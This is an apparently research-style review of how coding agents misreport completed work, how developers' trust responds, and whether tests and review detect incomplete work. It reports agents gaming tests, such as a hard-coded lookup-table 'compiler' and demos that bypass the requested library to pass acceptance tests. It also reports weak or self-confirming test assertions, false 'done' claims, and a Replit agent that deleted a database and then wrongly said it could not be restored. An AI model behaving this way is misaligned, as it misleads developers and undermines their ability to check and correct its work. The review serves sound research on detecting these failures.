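| Advani, AppWorld | False successes | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| Study of 8,600 sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | All sessions | About 2% |

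The 2% and the 37% are compatible because the first counts only severe cases, while the second also includes milder ones, such as the list with a "Load more" button. Most unfaithful claims probably fall between these extremes, misleading someone about the state of the work without causing a disaster. A team deciding how much to check needs to know the share of reports with a false claim that would change a decision, such as whether to merge, and neither figure quite measures that.

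How often agents oversell their work also depends on the type of work. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects that his own habits make overselling more common and more visible, because he gives agents very difficult tasks that are hard to check and leaves them to run unattended for long periods. A developer who asks for small changes and tries each one would see less of it. In Advani's results, false successes made up a smaller share of failures on the hardest AppWorld tasks (70.1%) than on the easiest (88.2%), but agents presumably fail more of the hard tasks, so the total number of false claims could still be higher there.

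The first three studies also don't independently confirm one another. Yang and colleagues drew all their sessions from SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their 20,574 sessions from it, and Yang and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' labels as the starting point for their own categories. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, 82.9% of the sessions came from Claude Code. If Claude models tend to end tasks in a particular way, that tendency would show up in all three studies and look like a property of coding agents in general.

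The remaining 14,789 sessions in Tang and colleagues' study came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and they include all the sessions inside code editors. Misreporting made up 20.36% of the breakdowns in those editor sessions, so the problem also occurs outside SWE-chat. This is the best independent support available from real projects, but it doesn't give the rate of misreporting per report.

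### What would settle the rate for current models

Tang and colleagues' sessions end in April 2026, and none of these studies gives a reliable rate of false reports for each coding model now in use. A better estimate would need a random sample of recent reports from several agents, with the exact model version recorded for each report. The sample should cover both private company projects and public ones, and include abandoned sessions.

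Such a study would also need more than transcripts. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original environments, so some claims stayed unresolved. If the software around the agent saved the code and its environment at the time of each report, an annotator could run the program to check the claim. This would help most with outcome claims, which annotators often can't settle from the log alone. The annotators should not know which model wrote the report, and they should record whether each false claim would have changed a decision.

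Sampling ordinary work would still not allow a fair comparison between models, since people give different models different tasks. Researchers would have to give each agent the same realistic tasks, including some that it can't finish. The set would have to be fairly large, because distinguishing an agent with unfaithful claims in 37% of its reports from one with them in 30% would require labeling about 700 reports from each.

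## How repeated misreporting changes trust and delegation

Even if agents severely misrepresent their success in only 2% of sessions, a developer who runs 20 sessions a day will encounter a case every two or three days. They might respond by delegating less, checking more, or complaining and carrying on as before. Plenty of people seem to carry on. In a survey of current users by Wu and colleagues, many developers said they often met false claims of completion, though the survey excluded anyone who had stopped using agents.

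Direct evidence about coding agents is scarce. Most of what researchers know about how people lose and regain trust in machines comes from experiments with robots and decision aids.

### After people see a machine fail

According to a view that goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray, people decide whether to delegate a job by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in doing the job themselves. They are more likely to rely on the machine when their trust in it is greater than their self-confidence, according to the literature review in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

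The same false reports could therefore end delegation for one developer and not for another. A developer who writes SQL every day can take the database work back, but one who has never written Go may lose just as much trust in the agent's Go code and still have no better option. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for working without an agent are consistent with this. About 59% did so when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task.

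People can also overreact to mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the alternative. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes people as losing more trust after a few visible errors than the evidence would justify under Bayesian updating.

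Suppose a developer has checked 20 reports from an agent and found 18 accurate, so they expect about 90% of its reports to be accurate. Two of the next five are false, which brings the record to 21 accurate reports out of 25, or 84%. If all the reports are alike, the developer should expect slightly more false reports than before, which is hardly a reason to stop using the agent.

Two false reports about the same database may mean the agent is weak at that kind of work, which would justify a larger loss of trust. Breakdowns also tend to recur in a project's next session, so it is probably sensible for a developer to check more carefully for a while, especially on the kind of work that went wrong.

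Other research suggests that people change their minds too slowly. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, cites evidence that people update their expectations of such systems conservatively from one task to the next. Early experiences then disproportionately influence what they delegate later. Slow updating is compatible with algorithm aversion if people react strongly to an obvious error but barely notice a subtle one. An agent that does well in its first week might keep a developer's trust through several false reports, as long as none of them causes an obvious failure.

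In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants operate a robot through difficult scenarios in which its autonomous mode became less reliable at different times. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust and when and how often they switched modes. However, their trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If developers are similar, someone who wrote a vague prompt might blame the prompt for a false report and trust the agent as much as before.

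The later experiment measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found that early drops in reliability reduced trust, but that ratings taken only at the end did not show the loss. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's reliability. A survey that asks developers only once how much they trust an agent could likewise miss the effect of a month when the agent was unreliable.

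The robot in the second experiment could also display how confident it was. This feedback changed how people divided control with the robot, independently of their trust in it. That is encouraging for reports that admit doubt, because a developer who reads "I haven't tested this on the server" might test it there without changing how much they trust the agent.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

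An agent caught in a false report often apologises, explains what went wrong and promises to check next time. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert have tested how such statements affect a robot's reputation.

In Esterwood and Robert (2022), *Having the Right Attitude*, 100 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the one on a monitor. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth picks, so it was right 70% of the time. Participants rated their trust just before and after each error.

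The researchers assigned 20 people to each of five groups, which differed in what the robot did after every error: it apologised, denied the mistake, explained that the serial number was wrong, promised to do better, or said nothing. In the silent group, trust fell by about the same amount after each of the three errors: 1.08, 0.93 and 1.00 points more than in a comparison group whose robot made no errors.

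The robot's words made little difference. The five groups did not differ significantly in how much trust they lost after any of the three errors. But after the second error, a promise limited the loss among people who already liked the idea of working with robots. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

A larger experiment, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), had 240 participants and again involved three mistakes. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) measured perceived trustworthiness in terms of ability, integrity (honesty and adherence to principles) and benevolence (goodwill). Apologies, explanations and promises restored the robot's perceived benevolence but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials did worst on every measure.

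Esterwood (2023) acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* that the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it couldn't trace how each of the three mistakes changed people's opinions. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the robot may have erred again before trust had time to recover. In a different robot experiment, people saw the robot as reliable again once it succeeded, whatever kind of failure had come before. A run of good work may repair trust better than anything the robot says.

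Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports on a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Verbal repairs worked better than no repair, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the effect too small to be useful in practice.

This may be good for calibration, even if it sounds bad for robot designers. A robot that picks the wrong box three times in ten should lose some trust, and an apology doesn't make it read serial numbers more accurately. A developer would likewise be worse off if an apology from a coding agent fully restored their trust. An explanation is more useful when it contains something the developer can check. In the case of the missing database tables, the user could confirm the agent's eventual explanation by reading the setup routine, then restart the server to see whether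 the repair worked.

Promises are a riskier way to repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a way for robots to handle failures, cites research in which a broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler repairs did, and evidence that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate. A coding agent is poorly suited to keeping promises because it often starts the next session with no memory of the last one. "I'll run the tests before reporting next time" means little unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions, and even then the agent may not follow them.

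The denials in these experiments come closest to a false work report. The robot in the 2022 study said, "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong," when the participant could see from the serial number that this was untrue. An agent that repeats "Done" after a user has found the fault does much the same. An agent's first false "Done" is different, because the user has no similar evidence to check it against and may believe it for weeks.

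### A false "done" as a missed alarm

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warning systems, distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. He calls acting when it sounds compliance, and relaxing when it is silent reliance. This use of "reliance" is narrower than acting on any report without checking it. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the household starts ignoring it, and compliance falls. If it stays silent during a fire, reliance falls, and people keep checking the kitchen themselves afterwards.

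A work report can give the all-clear or warn of a problem, and it can be right or wrong in each case:

| | The work is complete | The work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports "done" | Correct all-clear | False "done", equivalent to a missed alarm |
| The agent reports a problem | Needless warning, equivalent to a false alarm | Useful warning |

Meyer's distinction predicts that a developer who has met several false "done" reports will check good news more often but still act on a message that the tests failed, because the agent's warnings have been accurate. It predicts the opposite effect for needless warnings. If an agent adds "some changes may be incomplete" to every report, the developer will soon stop reading that sentence and miss it when it is true. Robot operators who received repeated warnings also became slower to attend to them.

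The two effects are probably not completely separate. A developer who no longer believes an agent's reports of success may stop reading any of its reports, including the accurate warnings.

Developers also discover needless warnings sooner than false reports of "done". Following up a warning shows them that nothing is wrong, but they discover a false "done" only if they check the work or something breaks.

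Suppose an agent sends 100 "done" reports, 20 of them false. The developer checks ten at random and finds two false ones on average. If a third of the other 18 later cause visible trouble, the developer learns of six more. Knowing of only eight, the developer may think 8% of the reports are false, when 20% are.

Now suppose they start checking 80 reports out of every 100. They find 16 false ones, and perhaps one more causes trouble later, so the apparent rate rises to about 17%. The agent seems to have become twice as unreliable, even though it hasn't changed. A team that starts checking carefully should expect this.

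Wu and colleagues found some evidence that developers want agents to check in about the kinds of problems that have made them intervene before. Among developers who intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of other developers. Those who intervened because the agent changed more than they asked for were more likely to want a pause when it departed from the original plan (59% compared with 34%). The difference was largest among developers who intervened because of excessive time or cost, 63% of whom wanted the agent to check in when it exceeded the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of the rest.

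Bad experiences may lead developers to supervise agents in more specific ways instead of distrusting them in general. But the survey answers describe what developers want rather than what they do. Only 14 of the 70 pairs of intervention reasons and desired pauses showed a significant association, and none of the 14 involved risky commands. In the same survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved more actions without close review.

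### What happens when a developer objects

Yang and colleagues provide the best record of how developers react to a false report. They traced 286 cases from when the user first saw the report until work on the problem ended. In every case, the user had challenged a claim, and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it.

Most cases took more than an objection and a reply. They averaged 4.3 further user turns, with a median of three, and the longest tenth took nine or more. On average, the agent made about 35 tool calls per case and spent 12.71 minutes responding and running commands. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

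These minutes don't measure the developer's working time. They leave out the gap between the agent's message and the developer's next one, when the developer may have been reading code, restarting a server or taking a break. They include time when the agent was working and the developer could do something else. The logs also miss some activity. The developer could have lost more or less time than the minutes show, but a typical case seems to be an interruption of several minutes.

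Some of this work would have been necessary even if the agent had reported honestly. In r6748, for example, someone still had to push the merge to the contributor's fork. An honest report could have saved the user from having to find the problem and argue about it, but the repair would have taken about the same effort.

Users were often dissatisfied. A language model labelled the emotions in 849 of their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They classed 40.28% of the messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Much of the difference comes from the first objections, about 74% of which were dissatisfied. The rate in the messages that followed was 30.71%, still well above the comparison figure. Less than 1% of messages were abusive.

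Dissatisfied users did not necessarily stop cooperating. Two were plainly annoyed but still checked the results and gave the agent better information. One tried a supposed fix with a new build and a new checkpoint, then told the agent that it was "broken still". The other had asked for repairs to a build that failed on Windows and, when the automated checks still failed after several attempts, offered to move the session to a Windows machine so that the agent could investigate there.

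Dissatisfaction is not a measure of lost trust, and Yang and colleagues say their data do not show that misreporting changed anyone's trust. Broken software annoys users even when the agent is honest about it, and the comparison messages came from sessions that may have been going well. The 849 messages also do not represent 849 people, because the same user can send several.

The way the researchers selected cases also favours people who persisted. Someone who closed the window after a false "Done" and wrote the code by hand would not appear in the sample. The cases therefore show how people behave when they stay to sort the problem out, but they can't be used to estimate how many people stay.

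### Why developers may carry on

Developers can lose patience with an agent and still find it useful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 76% thought they were worth the money. A developer may tolerate a false report that wastes ten minutes if the agent saved two hours earlier in the day.

For 11 of the 12 agent problems in the survey, developers who encountered the problem more often were less likely to think agents were worth their cost. But the associations were modest. For plausible but incorrect output, the correlation was -0.26, so many developers who often saw it still thought the agent was worth paying for.

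Some developers also have little choice about using AI. One respondent complained that AI created more work than it saved because it added so many lines of code with each change, then wrote that "we are very pressured to use it." This person's continued use is almost no evidence of trust. A manager who looked only at how many tasks developers gave to agents could easily overestimate how much they trusted them.

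Repeated problems could even reduce checking if they wear people out. More than half of the developers (57%) found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether an agent's output was correct and complete. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers were somewhat more likely to say this if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (a correlation of 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). The associations are weak, and Wu and colleagues cannot tell which came first. A tired developer could plausibly become more suspicious of an agent's report that the work is done but less able to check it.

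### A deleted database and a new approval rule

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a user's database. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

Most false reports make the work sound better than it is, but this one made the damage sound worse than it was. A user who believed it might have given up on recovery and started rebuilding the data by hand. The natural check was to try the restore, preferably into a separate copy so that it could not overwrite anything else. A claim that something is impossible deserves the same scrutiny as a claim that it is finished, at least when believing it would lead someone to abandon useful work.

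Amazon tightened its review of AI-assisted changes in response to outages rather than false reports. In March 2026, its managers called a large group of engineers together after major outages in its online retail business, according to Futurism, which relied on reporting by the Financial Times. The managers said that "gen-AI assisted changes" may have been a contributing factor. Junior and mid-level engineers now had to report AI-assisted changes and get a senior engineer's approval for them.

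Nothing in this account suggests that an agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't, and Amazon's managers said only that AI may have contributed. The case still shows how an organisation can react to failures. Amazon added a check at the point where a change could affect customers, rather than banning the tools or leaving each engineer to decide how much to trust them.

The reported rule is blunt. It applies based on an engineer's rank and use of AI, whether the change affects the checkout page or an internal note. A junior engineer who has used an agent carefully for months faces the same requirement as one who accepts everything it produces. That may be reasonable right after an outage, when nobody is sure which changes are dangerous. If the rule stays in place, though, the company would need to record which approvals catch problems in order to have a good reason to relax or tighten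 it.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

The robot experiments support the prediction that repeated visible failures reduce trust and that apologies do little to restore it. But they don't show how much more often a developer will run the tests after such failures. In the warehouse task, participants had to inspect every box whatever they thought of the robot, so losing trust couldn't lead them to check more.

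The participants also saw each mistake within seconds. A developer may discover a false report weeks later, after using the agent successfully on 50 other tasks, and may not remember which session it came from. Developers will probably react less strongly when they can't easily connect the failure to the report. But a false report that leads to a failed release could do much more harm than a wrong box in a 20-minute task, and the developer might remember it for years.

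Picking the wrong box is a failure of ability, but a false report may look like a failure of honesty. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a study of people working with robots, found that failures of competence mainly reduced trust in performance, while failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust. A developer who thinks the agent made a mistake might respond to a false "Done" by asking for better tests, whereas one who thinks it lied might doubt everything else in the report.

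Agents also change more often than laboratory robots do. A developer who lost trust in one model may be using its successor a few months later, possibly under the same product name, and some of their caution may be out of date. But the new version may still have the same problem, since more capable models do not always report unfinished work more accurately.

Even the research on language models doesn't quite match the developer's situation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* studies a single choice between relying on the AI's output and acting alone. A developer who doubts a coding agent can also give it a smaller task, ask for a test, switch to another model, or let it finish and inspect the result.

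### Following the same developers over time

None of these studies follows the same developers through a series of false reports, as a study of trust would need to. Yang and colleagues call for longitudinal research, but mainly to see which parts of a report people use and whether false claims spread into later work.

An experiment could give two groups of developers the same series of tasks in a test environment, with an agent that fails at the same points for everyone. The agent would admit each failure to one group and report success to the other. Both groups would receive equally bad work, so any difference in their later behaviour would come from the reports. If the first group went from checking 30% of reports to checking 45%, and the second went from 30% to 60%, then 15 percentage points of the second group's increase would be due to the failures themselves and the other 15 to the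 false reports.

The developers would have to find out about the failures for the false reports to change their behaviour. The researchers could reveal some failures immediately and others several tasks later, to test whether late discovery has less effect. Afterwards, they should tell the developers which reports were false. The study should not use real customer data.

Before each decision, the developers could estimate the chance that the report is true. Researchers would then record whether the developers checked it, what they checked, and whether they gave the agent a similar task again. Belief and behaviour need separate measurements because people can become more doubtful without changing what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly separates whether repeated evidence changes people's stated beliefs at all, how far those beliefs move when they do, and how the changes relate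 to delegation. It also cites reviews that found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions, so the researchers would have to choose their measures before they began.

More checking is not always better. A developer who rejects every report after two false ones will never accept a false claim, but will waste a lot of good work. The study should therefore calculate misuse and disuse for each developer before and after the false reports. It should also record what the false claims were about, to show whether a developer's trust has become more specific or has fallen in general. For example, after a false claim about a database, a developer might check only database work more carefully, or might also start checking every spelling correction.

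The tasks should continue long enough after the last false report to see whether trust returns. One group could receive an apology and then 30 accurate reports, while another receives only the 30 accurate reports. If trust recovers at the same rate in both groups, the apology made no difference.

Such an experiment would still leave out deadlines, pressure from managers and the consequences of a failed release. A second study could follow volunteers at work for several months. Their tools could record whether they opened the diff or ran a test before merging, and someone else could check a random sample of the agent's reports, including those that nobody had questioned. The researchers would need to note every change of model and keep in touch with developers who stopped using the agent, because those developers may have lost the most trust and would otherwise be missing from the data.

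## Whether passing tests and human review show that work is complete

A developer who doubts a report that work is done will usually run the tests, and may ask a colleague to review the change. Under the first view, a passing test run is one of the main kinds of evidence. Under the second, an agent builds its record largely from work that passed tests and review. Both views therefore depend on tests and review being fairly reliable.

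### Agents that pass every test they can see

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 systems programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could run the visible tests as often as it liked, and they checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests, which the agent never saw, combined features the way a real user would. They added no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets. The researchers measured the difference:

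gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but many did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method used to choose which attempts to develop further.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method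 selected the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The agent could truthfully have reported "all tests pass", and a developer who checked the log would have found a genuine test run.

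The largest gaps (those at the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size was only a rough predictor. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agent more tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

The study calls the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that isn't gaming the tests could also score lower on the held-out ones. A human programmer might too, but the study doesn't compare the agents with people who had the same visible tests. Whatever the cause, the visible pass rate was a poor guide to whether the program worked.

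### When the agent can run the acceptance tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when an agent can run the tests used to judge its work. They asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions required a reusable library, a package of components that other developers could put into their own applications. A working version of the table served as the specification, so there was little doubt about how the new one should behave.

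The researchers had 222 tests of that behaviour, such as sorting and selecting rows. The tests ran against a small demo application, because a library does nothing until an application uses it. There were 18 runs, three for each combination of two models and three setups. The agents never saw the tests' code. In six runs they couldn't use the tests. In the other 12 they could run them and see the name of each test and whether it passed. Six of those 12 runs came with a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid" and not the goal, and the other six had looser instructions.

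| Access to the tests | Scores, Claude Opus 4.7 | Scores, GPT-5.5 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Can run them, with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Can run them, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents without access to the tests built real but unfinished libraries. When agents had access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other run scored 161, and its agent never ran the tests. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one of four main functions directly into the demo, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent wrote no library and put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines. It still listed "standalone table primitives" among its deliverables, next to a count of 222 passing tests.

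Ma and colleagues confirmed these findings by replacing a library function with one that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the demo couldn't have been using the library to resize columns. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The tests correctly checked how the table behaved, and the table in the demo behaved properly. But they didn't check whether developers could reuse it elsewhere, which was the other half of the request. A score of 165 was a fair measure of an unfinished library because the agent had never run the tests. When an agent had worked towards the score, even 222 was weak evidence that a usable library existed.

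The comparison covered one task, with two models in one product. The problem appeared in two runs with the warning and five without it, but the two sets of instructions also differed in several other ways, so the warning alone may not explain the difference. Ma and colleagues do not establish how common the behaviour is in other agents.

### What a test needs in order to detect a fault

The researchers supplied the tests in both of these studies. In ordinary work, the agent often writes the tests itself, and passing them can be even weaker evidence that the work is complete.

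A test can detect a fault only if it runs the code with an input that triggers the fault, checks the result, and expects the right result. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more and charges £4 on smaller ones. An agent writes code that gives free delivery only above £50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 wrongly pays £4. Here are five tests the agent could write:

| Test | Outcome | Reason |
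|---|---|---|
| Calculate delivery for a £50 order and check nothing | Passes | The test has nothing to compare |
| Check that delivery for a £50 order is a number | Passes | £4 is a number |
| Check that delivery for an £80 order is free | Passes | This order doesn't trigger the fault |
| Check that delivery for a £50 order costs £4 | Passes | The agent copied the expected charge from the program's output |
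| Check that delivery for a £50 order is free | Fails | The expected charge comes from the shop's rule |

An agent could write the first four and truthfully report that every test passed. The fourth does the most harm, because it will fail when someone corrects the code, and that person may think the correction is wrong.

An assertion is the line in a test that makes the check. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) searched for assertions in the test code that five coding agents had added in 33,596 pull requests. Of 86,156 sets of changes to test files, 80.2% contained no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

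That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they were, because when an agent added to an existing test file, the search didn't count the assertions already in it. Among newly created files, which don't have this problem, the share with a strong assertion ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data also end in July 2025. However, Banik and colleagues counted any comparison with a specific value as strong, so the fourth test in the table would qualify.

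In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 attempts to fix real issues in Python projects. Five of the six models wrote enough tests to compare, and all five wrote more statements that print a value than assertions. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for an issue it went on to solve, they contained on average about 20 such statements and five assertions. Printing helps an agent see what a program does, but a wrong printed value won't make a later test run fail.

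Writing tests also had little visible connection with solving the issue. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of 500 issues, the same number as before. The other three models they tried solved slightly fewer issues when the instructions were changed to encourage or discourage tests, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The study can't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests, but a developer learns very little about whether a fix works from seeing new test files in a pull request.

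Newer results are more favourable to agents. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 working projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write replacements, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They then planted small bugs in the code, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and counted how many the tests caught:

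mutation score = planted bugs that make at least one test fail ÷ all planted bugs

On average, the agents' tests caught more bugs than the human-written tests. The difference was smaller on larger projects, where Codex's tests only matched the human-written ones. Some of the advantage came from the number of tests, since Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as the original programmers.

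*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and compared those that showed signs of agent involvement to others from the same project. The agent-supported pull requests added tests that were more likely to contain an assertion (odds 1.71 times as high). *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) also found that agents' assertions were not dramatically weaker than people's. Milanese and colleagues studied only merged work, and developers may have improved the tests before merging, which could explain part of the contrast with the 80.2% that Banik and colleagues found.

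However, a high mutation score doesn't show that the tests expect the right results. The test that expects a £4 charge on a £50 order would catch a planted bug that changed the charge to £5. Pasternak and colleagues used projects that already worked, so an agent could usually find the right result by copying the program's output. An agent testing its own new code can't assume that the output is right. Even on the working projects, Codex kept a faulty check in 75 of the 675 runs that the researchers examined (11.1%). In some, it identified the program's behaviour as wrong but still wrote a test that expected it. In others, it weakened an assertion so much that the test no longer checked what it was supposed to.

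Tests can also go out of date without failing. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. In their own data, agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than other pull requests, but modified and deleted them less often. In this way, a test suite can keep growing and passing while some of its tests check things that no longer matter.

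### What maintainers reject

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to merge them, without knowing who wrote each one. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Chen and colleagues also used.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' results by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

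The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. A patch with clumsy style may be finished in every way that a user would notice, so the rejections don't show that half of those patches were incomplete. The other two reasons are more serious, because many developers would expect passing tests to rule them out. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again.

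The five models date from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is from agents' pull requests meant to make software faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 of these fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could help show that the fix hadn't broken anything, but not that it had made the program faster.

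Maintainers had accepted all 30 of these fixes, but they don't seem to have been careless about agents' work in general, since they merged 41% of the agents' pull requests in the study, compared with 80% of the human ones. Perhaps they judged the fixes mainly by reading them, and a change can look as if it should speed up a program without doing so.

METR's baseline also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on one person's approval. Its maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, all of which had previously passed review in the same projects. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. But on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls that another reviewer would have decided differently.

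### How people read what an agent did

Reviewers can look for mistakes in the agent's trace, a readable account of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In their first study, one participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The trace showed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

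The researchers then redesigned the display to list the task's requirements with a tick or a cross beside each one, set out the agent's assumptions, and link both to the evidence. Twelve people used the old and new displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that both of the extra correct judgements came from people accepting right answers they had rejected with the old display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so misuse stayed at 46%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

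A likely reason is that the display ticked any requirement the agent believed it had met, even when the agent was wrong. People also tended to accept a wrong answer when the agent's approach seemed sensible. In an earlier comparison of three designs, participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements, although the designs were not tested on the same mix of tasks. Reviewers may do better to start from the request than from the agent's account of its work.

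The study had only 12 participants, so the effect on accuracy could be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks. The participants also weren't reviewing code, which a programmer can check by running a test. Most people have no similar way to check an answer from the web. But Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw similar habits in four software engineers who used a coding agent to write a script for copying data between Excel files.

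All four engineers in the study paid close attention while they planned the task. Two looked away from the screen as the agent worked, and a third reacted to the agent's text with a remark that became the paper's title. At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file looked right. None could then say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what its first function did.

Four engineers from one company can't establish how engineers behave in general. A reviewer also doesn't need to know the number of functions, and it was sensible to check the Excel file first because that was what the user had asked for. One engineer found faults in the file this way and had the agent correct them. But a script that works on the current files may fail on later ones, and only two of the engineers could adequately analyse whether it would handle unusual cases. If attention usually falls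 during a task, it will be lowest when the agent says that the work is done.

Changing how people supervise agents may help less than hoped. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

### Checks that are harder to satisfy by accident

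The evidence is strongest for held-out tests, which exposed both the lookup table and the database whose features didn't work together. But they are only useful while the agent can't work towards them. If a developer passes every failure back to the agent, it can fit its code to those tests too, much as the Copilot agents did when they could see which tests failed. A team would need to keep some tests for the final decision, or write new ones after each round of repairs. These tests should combine features, because the faulty database would probably have passed a second set of single-feature tests.

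Preventing the agent from editing the tests stops it from weakening an assertion until the test passes. A build server can enforce this by restoring the approved test files before each run. The restriction wouldn't have helped with the C compiler or the missing library, since neither agent had to change a test to get a high score.

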